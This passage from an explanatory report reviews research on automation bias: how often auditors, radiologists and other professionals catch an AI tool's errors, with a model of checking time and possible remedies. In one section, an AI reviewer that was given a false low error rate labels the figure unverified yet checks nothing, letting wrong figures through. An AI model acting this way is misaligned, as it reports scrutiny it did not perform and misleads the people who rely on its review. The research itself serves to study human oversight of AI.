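The workers were not professionals, and four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong, a far higher share than a firm would tolerate in an audit tool. The study also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of these mistakes people would have made on their own.

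### Better tools and less attention

A more accurate tool gives the reviewer less reason to check. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who judged from 44 job applications which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The right answers came from the candidates' real scores in an international test. Recruiters had a perfect tool, one that was right about 85 per cent of the time, one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, or no tool. Dell'Acqua told those with a tool how accurate it was.

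| | No tool | 75% accurate tool | 85% accurate tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |

Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a statistically clear difference. But recruiters with the better tool took about as long as those with no tool, so the weaker tool seems to have made its users more careful. The difference therefore does not quite show that the better tool made people less attentive. The two groups with tools also did not differ clearly in how much of each application they opened.

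The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters did better with the lower-quality tool, but the gap in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be chance. The difference approached conventional significance only on a ten-point scale that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the result on time. He also points out that the instructions described one tool as making "a few mistakes" and the other "some mistakes", so the recruiters may have reacted to the wording rather than the percentages. His main objection is that the better tool would have scored 85 per cent alone, but its users brought this down to 74. On that view, the recruiters interfered too much rather than paying too little attention.

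The same reviewer may accept some of the tool's errors and override many of its correct answers. But the argument for leaving the decision to the tool depends on knowing that it is right 85 per cent of the time. Dell'Acqua knew this from test scores, which an audit firm does not have for risk ratings.

### How much checking is worth the time

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a simple model of how much less reviewers might reasonably check when a tool improves. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by one researcher, who prepared it with substantial help from AI. The model's mathematics comes from classical search theory, which Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

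Suppose the tool's draft contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, the reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find it. Repairing it costs R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later, often of somebody else's time. The chance that V minutes of checking will find the error is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ at five minutes, the first five minutes of checking find 63 per cent of errors, and the next five find 63 per cent of the rest. Each extra minute therefore achieves less than the one before. The expected total cost of checking, repairs and missed errors is

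V + q × [R × (1 − e^(−V/κ)) + c × e^(−V/κ)]

The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later cost. Setting the two equal gives the best checking time:

V* = κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If the tool's error rate is below the threshold q†, checking costs more than it saves, and the best checking time is zero.

If κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, a missed error takes ten hours to put right and the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85 per cent. The table compares a reviewer who knows the tool's true error rate with one who believes it is a tenth of that.

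| Tool's true error rate | Well-informed reviewer: minutes of checking | Drafts still wrong | Over-trusting reviewer: minutes of checking | Drafts still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% | 6.3 | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 0.8 | 8.5% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% | 0 | 1% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |

A more accurate tool saves a well-informed reviewer time but does not improve the final work until the tool's error rate drops below the threshold. Until then, the reviewer offsets the improvement by checking less. This is reasonable, but a firm that buys a more accurate tool to reduce misstatements may not see fewer of them.

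The over-trusting reviewer does much worse. When the true error rate is 10 per cent, he or she checks for less than a minute instead of twelve and lets through ten times as many wrong drafts. A time sheet would show a saving of about 12 minutes per draft, but once the time taken up by the extra errors is included, the reviewer has lost 33.5 minutes.

A reviewer who knows exactly how good the tool is can still check too little, because c is the loss to everyone from a missed error and the reviewer may bear only part of it. Suppose a junior auditor on a tight budget treats that loss as one hour instead of ten. With c = 60, the threshold rises to 5/50, or 10 per cent. If the tool is wrong in one draft in ten, the junior's best checking time is zero. Training the junior in the tool's weaknesses would not change that calculation.

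The formula makes the strong assumptions that a draft contains at most one error and that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error. The second assumption is doubtful for errors the reviewer lacks the knowledge to spot, like those that most workers missed in the emissions experiment. Lijo's simulations show that the exact formula fails if the time needed to find errors follows a different pattern, though over-trust still never improves the work.

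### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer was a language model that checked short briefs, each containing nine figures drawn from three companies' filings. It could look up one line of a filing at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts were wrong.

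When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more at higher rates, as the model predicts. But in 96 per cent of reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine lines, and it switched from nothing to all nine at roughly the error rate where the prices in its instructions made a full check worthwhile.

In the test of over-trust, 30 per cent of drafts contained an error, but the reviewer's instructions gave the rate as 3 per cent. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups on average, and 22.5 per cent of the final briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate. Lijo also tried telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3 per cent figure as unverified but checked nothing.

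The reviewer corrected the figure whenever it looked at a line that exposed the mistake, so it missed errors only when it had not looked at any such line. The people in the flight simulators, by contrast, sometimes followed the aid even with contradicting evidence in front of them.

The test supports the direction of the model's predictions more than the formula itself. It used one AI model with the costs written into its instructions, and only 40 drafts for each version of the over-trust test, so it is not direct evidence about auditors. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Skill Tagging Speed but Degrades Accuracy* (2024) reports a loose parallel in humans. People who labelled educational material with AI suggestions saved almost half the time but were less accurate than people working alone. That experiment does not show whether they overrated the tool or simply cared more about saving time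 than avoiding errors.

### Rare errors

In Lijo's model, the reviewer decides to stop checking when errors are rare enough. But even people who keep looking miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images resembling luggage X-rays for particular objects. The volunteers missed about 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

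Because a good audit tool rarely makes errors, its reviewer mostly practises confirming correct answers. An auditor who has confirmed 99 correct dates in a row has had no practice at noticing a wrong one.

The better tool would still leave fewer errors in total. If half of a tool's suggestions are wrong and the reviewer misses 7 per cent of those, 3.5 per cent of the final answers are wrong. If 1 per cent of the suggestions are wrong and the reviewer misses 30 per cent of those, only 0.3 per cent of the final answers are wrong. But the reviewer catches a smaller share of the better tool's errors, so a firm cannot assume that the catch rate it measured on a poor tool will hold for a good one.

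### Fluent and confident wording

Language models add a difficulty that the flight-simulator aids did not have. A hesitant memo from a junior gives the manager a hint about where to look, but a model can write equally smooth prose whether or not its facts are right. NFRA's staff warned about fluent, well-presented output because of this danger.

In a 2024 experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues varied the wording of an AI's answers. About 400 people answered medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. They still followed some of its wrong answers.

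The experiment varied how certain the text sounded, not how well it read, so it is only partial evidence on fluency. The participants were also members of the public, and auditors may be less easily swayed. But it suggests that people trust an answer partly because of its tone, which can be the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Sophisticated tools and the partner's wishes

A tool's reputation can affect auditors' judgement even when its output stays the same. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment with 84 auditors on the value of goodwill, the amount a buyer paid for a business beyond its identifiable net assets. The company must write goodwill down if the business is no longer worth enough to support it. The client in the experiment saw no need for a write-down, but its valuation contained planted errors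 and inconsistencies that overstated the business's value.

Some auditors learned that the engagement partner thought earlier audits had been too sceptical, and others learned that the partner thought those audits had not been sceptical enough. The researchers also described the auditors' analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

When auditors were told that the partner wanted less scepticism, those who believed they had the more sophisticated tool gave more weight to the evidence that suited the partner. Auditors who thought the same tool was less sophisticated did not show this effect. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the description of the tool made no difference.

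The researchers think this happened because a sophisticated tool led auditors to expect a better evaluation from the partner if they reached the conclusion the client preferred. An auditor can notice the inconsistencies and still feel that an impressive tool makes it safer to play them down, so the problem is not inattention. The sample was small, and one of the researchers recruited it through a professional network, so the finding needs to be replicated. Still, the firms' own announcements describe their tools to staff in similarly flattering terms.

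### When preparing turns into reviewing

Over several years, reviewers may also lose the ability to catch the tool's errors, or never gain it. Junior auditors traditionally learned to recognise a suspicious contract by reading hundreds of ordinary ones. If a tool now reads the contracts and juniors approve the results, they get less of the experience needed to judge those results.

Holmstrom and Peters point out in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* that early-career tasks are prime candidates for automation. They also expect automation to reduce auditors' motivation. When AI does the work, auditors may feel less in control, less competent and less connected to colleagues, and may then put less thought into later tasks that do not involve AI.

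The paper proposes to test this by having some auditors work on an allowance for loan losses themselves while others prompt an AI tool to do it. One experiment would then measure junior auditors' motivation, and another would measure the quality of more senior auditors' judgement on a different task. The paper is a research proposal, so for now these are only predictions.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

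In the second stage of the video experiment, everyone worked without AI. Earlier practice with the restrained tool harmed annotators' performance in this stage. They may have grown used to looking mainly where the tool had made a mark.

People may also keep using a tool after noticing that it does worse work than they do. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), recruiters said they frequently used AI even though it often produced worse results than they could. Some described embarrassing moments after sending AI-written messages without even skimming them. According to the study, a loss of skill could eventually leave people unable to repair a process that relies too heavily on AI. These recruiters' own accounts show pressure and habit more clearly than any measured decline in skill.

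Today's audit managers learned the work before these tools existed and can still recognise a strange contract. Part of the danger for a firm is that their successors may not be able to, and the firm's records would look the same in both cases.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

In audit firms, a manager checks a junior's work, but this second check helps less when both people tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each of them catches 60 per cent of the tool's errors. If their misses are unrelated, the manager misses 40 per cent of the 40 per cent that the junior missed, so 16 per cent of the errors survive. If they miss exactly the same errors, the manager catches nothing the junior missed, and 40 per cent survive.

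Most real cases lie somewhere between. If ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, the share of errors that both miss is

0.16 + 0.24 × ρ

so a correlation of one half leaves 28 per cent of the errors in place.

The first reason to expect a positive correlation between reviewers' misses is that some errors are harder for everyone. In the emissions experiment, reviewers caught 82 per cent of swapped digits but only 31 per cent of errors that depended on an accounting rule. If the tool's errors were split evenly between these two kinds, and each reviewer caught them at these rates, a firm that knew only the average catch rate, 56.5 per cent, would expect two reviewers to miss 19 per cent of the errors. They would actually miss about 25 per cent, even if they worked separately and never saw each other's conclusions. Nearly all the remaining errors would be ones that depend on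 the accounting rule.

The second reason is that both reviewers see the same suggestion. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who corrected a machine's labels made more systematic errors, while people who labelled from scratch made more random ones. They also warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when the same suggestions influenced them all. In the contract example, a junior and a manager who work from the same list of 60 flagged contracts will both miss the ten that the tool wrongly left off.

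The third reason is that the manager knows the junior has already checked. Suppose the tool is wrong in 10 per cent of drafts, and the manager believes the junior checked each one for the recommended 12 minutes. Under Lijo's formula, the manager would then expect 0.85 per cent of drafts to be wrong, which is exactly the threshold at which further checking stops being worthwhile. If the manager faces the same costs as the junior, the manager's best checking time is zero. But if the junior over-trusted the tool and checked for less than a minute, 8.5 per cent of the drafts are wrong, and all of them reach the partner with two people's approval.

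Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews in a flight simulator were as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid did not announce, and to follow its wrong instructions.

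## How often reviewers catch the tool's errors

How much these weaknesses matter depends on the catch rate, the share of the tool's wrong suggestions that the reviewer corrects. In most experiments with doctors, it has been between a fifth and two thirds. There is no established figure for auditors, so any estimate has to use figures from other professions.

To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which suggestions were wrong. If a tool errs once in 100 suggestions, they would have to recheck about 10,000 suggestions from ordinary work to find 100 errors. Most researchers therefore plant errors or pick cases the tool got wrong. This makes errors easy to count, but the tool in the study then errs much more often than one a firm would normally buy.

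A low catch rate does not by itself show that the tool did harm, because some cases are hard and the reviewer might have got them wrong alone. The best studies also record how the same people did without the tool.

### Wrong ratings

Radiologists assign each mammogram a standard category, known as a BI-RADS category, according to how suspicious it looks. A suggested category resembles a suggested risk rating in auditing, except that researchers can use biopsies and later scans to check whether the category was right.

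In the best-known experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to categorise 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
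|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The figures for wrong suggestions are the catch rates. Even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the errors. The last column is a rough average for the 40 mammograms, on which the suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time. Accepting every suggestion without checking it would have been more accurate than the first two groups and nearly as accurate as the third.

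Dratsch and colleagues compared how radiologists rated mammograms when the AI's suggestions were right and when they were wrong. They did not compare readings with and without AI, so the results do not show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms alone. The tool was also simulated. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the experiment therefore measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, which may differ from how they work with a real product.

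A larger trial does include unaided judgements. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. Working alone, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. This loss is serious but much smaller than the falls in the mammography experiment, partly because it is measured against no advice rather than good advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites other research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

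AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. The researchers used a real tool and moved 30 per cent of its suggested categories by one step, which made them wrong but still plausible.

When the radiologists saw the tool's suggestion before deciding, they followed 65 of 180 wrong suggestions, or 36 per cent. When they saw it only after deciding, they changed their answer towards it in 61 of 180 cases, or 34 per cent. In a final round, heat maps of the areas that had influenced the tool roughly halved both figures.

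A radiologist who ignores a wrong suggestion can still choose another wrong category, so the catch rate was at most about two thirds. That is well above the rates from 2023, but only six radiologists took part, so the difference may reflect who they were. The two least experienced followed 42 per cent of the wrong suggestions they saw first, and the two most experienced followed 30 per cent.

None of these studies shows whether people treat a wrong rating differently because it comes from a machine. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of its five answers were correct. Either four answers were correct, which made the suggestion too harsh (the fair mark was 8), or only one was, which made it too lenient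 (the fair mark was 2). The researchers told each teacher that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked the teacher for a mark.

| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient by 3 | 1.94 | 1.82 |

On average, teachers removed slightly more than half of the three-mark error when the harsh mark came from a colleague, and slightly less than half when it came from AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 marks, or 22 per cent. The label made no clear difference for the lenient mark.

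These averages don't show how many teachers caught the error, because a gap of 1.5 could mean that every teacher moved halfway to the fair mark, or that half the teachers fully corrected the suggested mark and the others left it alone. Every suggestion was wrong, and no group marked the work without one, so nobody knows how far from 8 the teachers' marks would have been otherwise. Still, the list of correct answers made this error unusually easy to see.

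Goulas and colleagues think teachers accepted the harsh AI mark because they saw the system as competent. But the teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. It would also be risky to conclude that auditors will accept a tool's high risk ratings more readily than its low ones, because a high risk rating, unlike a harsh mark, means more work for the people who accept it.

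### False and missing flags

A reviewer can disagree with a wrong rating or a needless flag, but a missing flag gives them nothing to disagree with. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured how reviewers responded to missing and needless flags from a commercial tool. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases with it six weeks later. The researchers included 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 healthy women whom it had wrongly flagged, so it was wrong in nearly half the cases.

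Reading alone, the median reader found 71 per cent of the cancers that the tool had missed. With the tool, this catch rate fell to 39 per cent. Using the tool therefore appears to account for 32 percentage points of the misses, since readers missed 29 per cent of these cancers even without it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded a small drop in how often the readers' gaze settled on part of the image, from 0.47 to 0.44 times a second.

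Readers did better with the tool even when it falsely flagged healthy women, correctly clearing 39 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent when reading alone. This is odd, since a mark on a healthy breast should make a reader more suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the full study, describes one healthy woman whose images carried three marks, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall when reading alone, but only two did so with the tool, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

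Another possibility is that the readers recalled fewer women overall in the second round, which would reduce both false alarms and detected cancers. This cannot be ruled out because the AI round always came second. The researchers call this a pilot study and say its results should be interpreted with care.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists examine 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without a commercial tool. The tool flagged at least one false aneurysm in half the scans. Without the tool, the three least experienced radiologists rated the falsely flagged places as certainly normal 19 times out of 30. With it, they did so 7 times, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced radiologists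 gave that rating 19 times out of 30 both with and without the tool.

The tool also helped the least experienced group, who found 69 per cent of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the tool. However, the researchers had chosen half the scans because the tool had correctly flagged an aneurysm in them, so the experiment does not show what happens when the tool misses one. Each group also had only three people.

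In the aneurysm study and in both experiments with wrong BI-RADS categories, the most experienced radiologists were the hardest to mislead, but experience does not reliably protect against a tool's errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites research by Povyakalo and colleagues on older tools that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The marks raised the share of cancers found by the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best. Good readers find more cancers alone, so when the tool fails to mark a cancer, they are more likely to miss one they would otherwise have found.

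### Errors in drafted text

Language models usually give the reviewer a whole draft, in which one sentence may be wrong. In a simulation by Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 American primary-care physicians answered 18 patient messages using AI-written drafts. Four of the drafts contained planted errors that could have harmed the patient. On average the physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one physician caught all four.

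Between 35 and 45 per cent of the wrong drafts were sent unedited. Since the physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, they must have edited roughly a quarter of the wrong drafts without correcting the error. An edit is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer noticed the error. The study's main weaknesses are that it included few physicians and few errors, and no real patients.

Physicians in a planted-error study by Biro's team caught missing information at about the same rate as wrong statements, though omissions might be expected to be harder to catch, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). This may be because a physician already knows what a safe reply should contain. An auditor who knows what a revenue contract normally says might notice a missing clause in a summary, but that knowledge wouldn't help with an unflagged contract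 that nobody has opened.

AI checkers were, as expected, better at detecting added or altered facts than missing ones. Fox and colleagues gave language models pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with a planted error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the models scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs, depending on the design of the checker. When a fact was missing, they did so in only 50 to 63 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

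The high error rates in these experiments may be less artificial for drafted text. Fox and colleagues also report a test of three commercial AI scribes, tools that write up a consultation from a recording. Of the 565 notes the tools produced, 31 per cent contained at least one verified failure. A doctor who signs such notes therefore encounters errors far more often than an auditor who checks dates from a well-tested tool.

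Wrong advice from a language model can also mislead doctors trained to use it. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. All saw ChatGPT's recommendations for six written cases. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the group with unaltered advice. The trial was small, and because everyone had AI advice, it cannot show how either group would have done without it.

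### Reviewers who are harder on the machine

Some evidence points the other way. In many countries, two people read each screening mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of replacing the first reader with AI. Four radiologists acted as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women. They saw marks made by either another radiologist or a commercial AI tool, and could accept, remove or add marks. Each reading of a breast counted as one decision, for 1,760 in all.

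| First reader's result | Decisions | Second reader right | Second reader wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 | 32 |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 | 201 |
| Correct | 1,314 | 1,246 | 68 |

The second readers corrected 38 per cent of the missed cancers and 49 per cent of the false alarms. They also changed 68 right answers to wrong ones. Overall, errors fell by about a third, from 446 to 301. These totals cover both human and AI first readers.

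Sossavi and colleagues then compared AI and human first reads that were equally right or equally wrong. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first read came from AI, mainly because the second readers dismissed many of its false alarms. But AI had wrongly flagged more healthy breasts than the radiologists had, and the extra scrutiny did not make up for this. Final accuracy was 81 per cent when AI read first and 85 per cent when a radiologist did.

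Here too, how often reviewers caught an error depended on its type. Second readers dismissed 63 per cent of the tool's false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21 per cent of those on benign masses, which look more like cancer. These figures are rough estimates because the study had only four second readers and an unusually high share of cancers. The research team's affiliations include the tool's manufacturer.

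Reviewers can be too sceptical of an AI tool. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of 54,991 women, a panel of radiologists discussed mammograms flagged by either of two radiologists or an AI tool, and decided which women to recall. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the panel recalled 4.6 per cent of the women flagged only by AI, and 22 per cent of those recalled had cancer. The panel recalled 14.2 per cent of the women flagged by a single radiologist, and 3.4 per cent of those recalled had cancer.

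The panel therefore recalled 46 of every 1,000 women flagged only by AI and found about ten cancers. It recalled 142 of every 1,000 flagged by one radiologist and found about five. The panel may have dismissed some correct AI flags, but only later follow-up of the women it did not recall can show how many.

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) compared the displayed scores with those the tool should have shown. They found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

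The errors occurred in real work and nobody had planted them, so this is valuable evidence that reviewers can notice a faulty rating. Staff could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records, which gave them independent grounds to doubt it. The corrected score is only a better prediction, though, and can still be wrong about the child. The result therefore shows that staff distinguished good scores from bad ones to some extent, but it doesn't give a catch rate.

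### When the reviewer and the tool beat either alone

A modest catch rate may be enough if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. If a tool is right 70 per cent of the time, correcting half of its errors adds 15 percentage points to accuracy. The reviewer would cancel that gain by changing about 21 per cent of the tool's right suggestions to wrong ones. If the tool is right 95 per cent of the time, correcting half of its errors adds only 2.5 points, and spoiling about 2.6 per cent of the right suggestions would cancel the gain.

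The broadest survey of the evidence, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Results tended to be worse for tasks that involved choosing an answer, as reviewers of ratings and flags do, and better for tasks that involved creating content. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually lowered the result when the AI was better.

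The average covers many kinds of participants and tasks, so it does not show whether an experienced auditor improves on a particular contract tool. It does suggest that a firm should check this, especially if the tool is already better than its staff at the task.

More recent work suggests that the same people can trust a tool too little and check it too little. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but also made less effort when the AI was confident. Participants could therefore reject the AI's correct answers in some cases and miss its errors in others.

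A tool can improve professionals' average results even when they catch few of its errors. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports a study in which AI support made radiologists more accurate. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the study's 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms and found 87 per cent of cancers with the tool and 82 per cent without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* discusses the NHS readers' results alongside another study from July 2026, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to specialists in detecting cancer. The two results are compatible because a tool that is usually right helps in most cases and does harm in the few it gets wrong.

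### What is known about auditors

The auditing experiments described earlier measured reliance on AI, not how often auditors caught its errors. In the bank experiment no correct adjustment existed, and in the experiment on professional pride the specialist who used AI was always right. Measuring how often auditors catch errors would require mixing suggestions known to be wrong with right ones in a realistic audit file. Audit firms could run such a test, and some may have done so privately. But the six British firms that the FRC reviewed in 2024 did not formally measure how their tools affected audit quality.

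The closest field evidence concerns accountants who keep the books rather than auditors. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants and studied records from 79 small and medium-sized companies that used AI accounting software. Accountants who used AI finished the monthly accounts about seven and a half days sooner, and their ledgers were about 12 per cent more detailed. Experienced accountants seemed to use the software better, stepping in when its confidence in an entry was low.

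That is a sensible way to divide the work, but it does not address errors the software makes with high confidence. Choi and Xie did not plant errors, and faster, more detailed accounts are not necessarily more accurate.

Results from other professions may overstate or understate what auditors would catch, depending mostly on the kind of suggestion. Errors in extracted dates should be easier to catch than anything in the medical experiments, because the auditor can check the date in the contract. A radiologist spends about half a minute on a mammogram and cannot look up the answer. The closest evidence is the emissions experiment, in which online workers caught most simple slips but few of the errors that depended on a rule. Auditors would probably do better than those workers with rules they use often.

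The medical figures may overstate how often auditors would catch errors in risk ratings. Auditors rarely learn whether a rating was right, so they have less chance than radiologists to discover where a tool goes wrong. But an auditor has several weeks for the work and knows the client's business, much as the child-welfare staff knew more about the family than the score reflected.

The biggest concern is what the tool fails to flag. The NHS readers had the whole image in front of them, but an auditor may read only a sample of the unflagged contracts. In the example of 1,000 contracts, an auditor who reads 60 of the 940 unflagged ones at random can expect to catch at most about 6 per cent of the higher-risk contracts that the tool missed, however carefully they read.

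Errors are also much rarer in a good audit tool than in these experiments, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Real consequences for the auditor and further layers of review help catch more of them, though not always many more. None of the studies supports assuming that professionals catch nearly all of a tool's errors. Until a firm has measured how many its own reviewers catch, it would be safer to assume that they catch between a third and a half of wrong ratings and needless flags, and far fewer missing flags unless they read the items the tool didn't flag.

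| Kind of suggestion | Share of errors caught | Who took part | How well it carries over to auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rating | 20–45% (Dratsch and colleagues); at most about 64% (AuntMinnieEurope) | Radiologists | Loosely, because auditors seldom learn the right rating |
| Flag (needless) | 39% (Taib and colleagues); 49%, with human and AI first readers combined (Sossavi and colleagues) | Radiologists and other mammogram readers | Fairly well, though an auditor can test the item further |
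| Missing flag | 39% (Taib and colleagues); 38%, with human and AI first readers combined (Sossavi and colleagues) | Radiologists and other mammogram readers | Probably too high, because auditors may never open unmarked items |
| Extracted fact | 82% for swapped digits, 31% for errors that depend on a rule (Beck and colleagues) | Online workers, not professionals | Fairly well for simple slips, if the auditor opens the source |

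## What makes the check more effective

Firms can improve on these catch rates, but most remedies work on only one kind of error, and trials support some of them only weakly. Explanations of the tool's output, the remedy software makers offer most often, sometimes make reviewers worse at catching errors. Problems the tool fails to flag are the hardest to address, because most remedies only help reviewers examine what the tool has produced.

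### Deciding before the suggestion appears

A firm can require reviewers to record their own view before they see the tool's suggestion, so that they can compare the two.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested the order of these steps on 70 American doctors, who diagnosed difficult written cases. One group used a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other worked alone first, then gave the AI their answers and received its own assessment, with a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with theirs.

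| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors working alone | 75% |
| Own view first, then AI | 82% |
| AI from the start | 85% |

The three-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. But doctors who used the AI from the start scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who formed a view first. Forming a view first also took about a minute longer per case.

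This is a poor test of a safeguard. The AI scored 87 per cent alone and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so doctors who relied on it more would do better. The Milan mammography study did include wrong suggestions, and deciding first made almost no difference there.

Recording a view may also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found, in an exploratory analysis of only 27 people, that those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, even after controlling for which answer was right. This reluctance can preserve wrong first answers as well as right ones.

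The tool should not have access to the reviewer's judgement either. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it drew on those answers anyway. An audit platform should therefore generate and store the tool's rating before the auditor enters one.

For a handful of risk ratings, all this costs little. For 1,000 dates it would mean doing the tool's work again.

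### Sources on the same screen

Linking each claim to its source reduces the effort of checking, so a reviewer who weighs effort against risk should check more. How often people check also depends on where the source appears. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 members of the public whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Each claim had two evidence documents that opened within the same screen, and 64 per cent of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier research that used links to outside pages, people clicked on a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. The tasks differed, so the location of the documents may explain only part of the gap.

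Participants still used 36 per cent of the AI's wrong verdicts and declined to use 27 per cent of its right ones, so having the evidence to hand is evidently not enough for an effective check.

The case for showing the source is stronger for extracted dates, because the source usually shows whether the date is correct. If displaying the clause beside the date cut each check from two minutes to 30 seconds, checking 1,000 dates would take about eight hours instead of 33. But a link leads only to the passage the tool used, so the screen should also list the contract's amendments and show which ones the tool read.

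Links help even less with omissions. Williams (2026) notes in *From Process to Evidence* that a lawyer can look up an invented case, but nothing in a draft shows that the tool left out a controlling case. The lawyer can find the missing case only by redoing the research.

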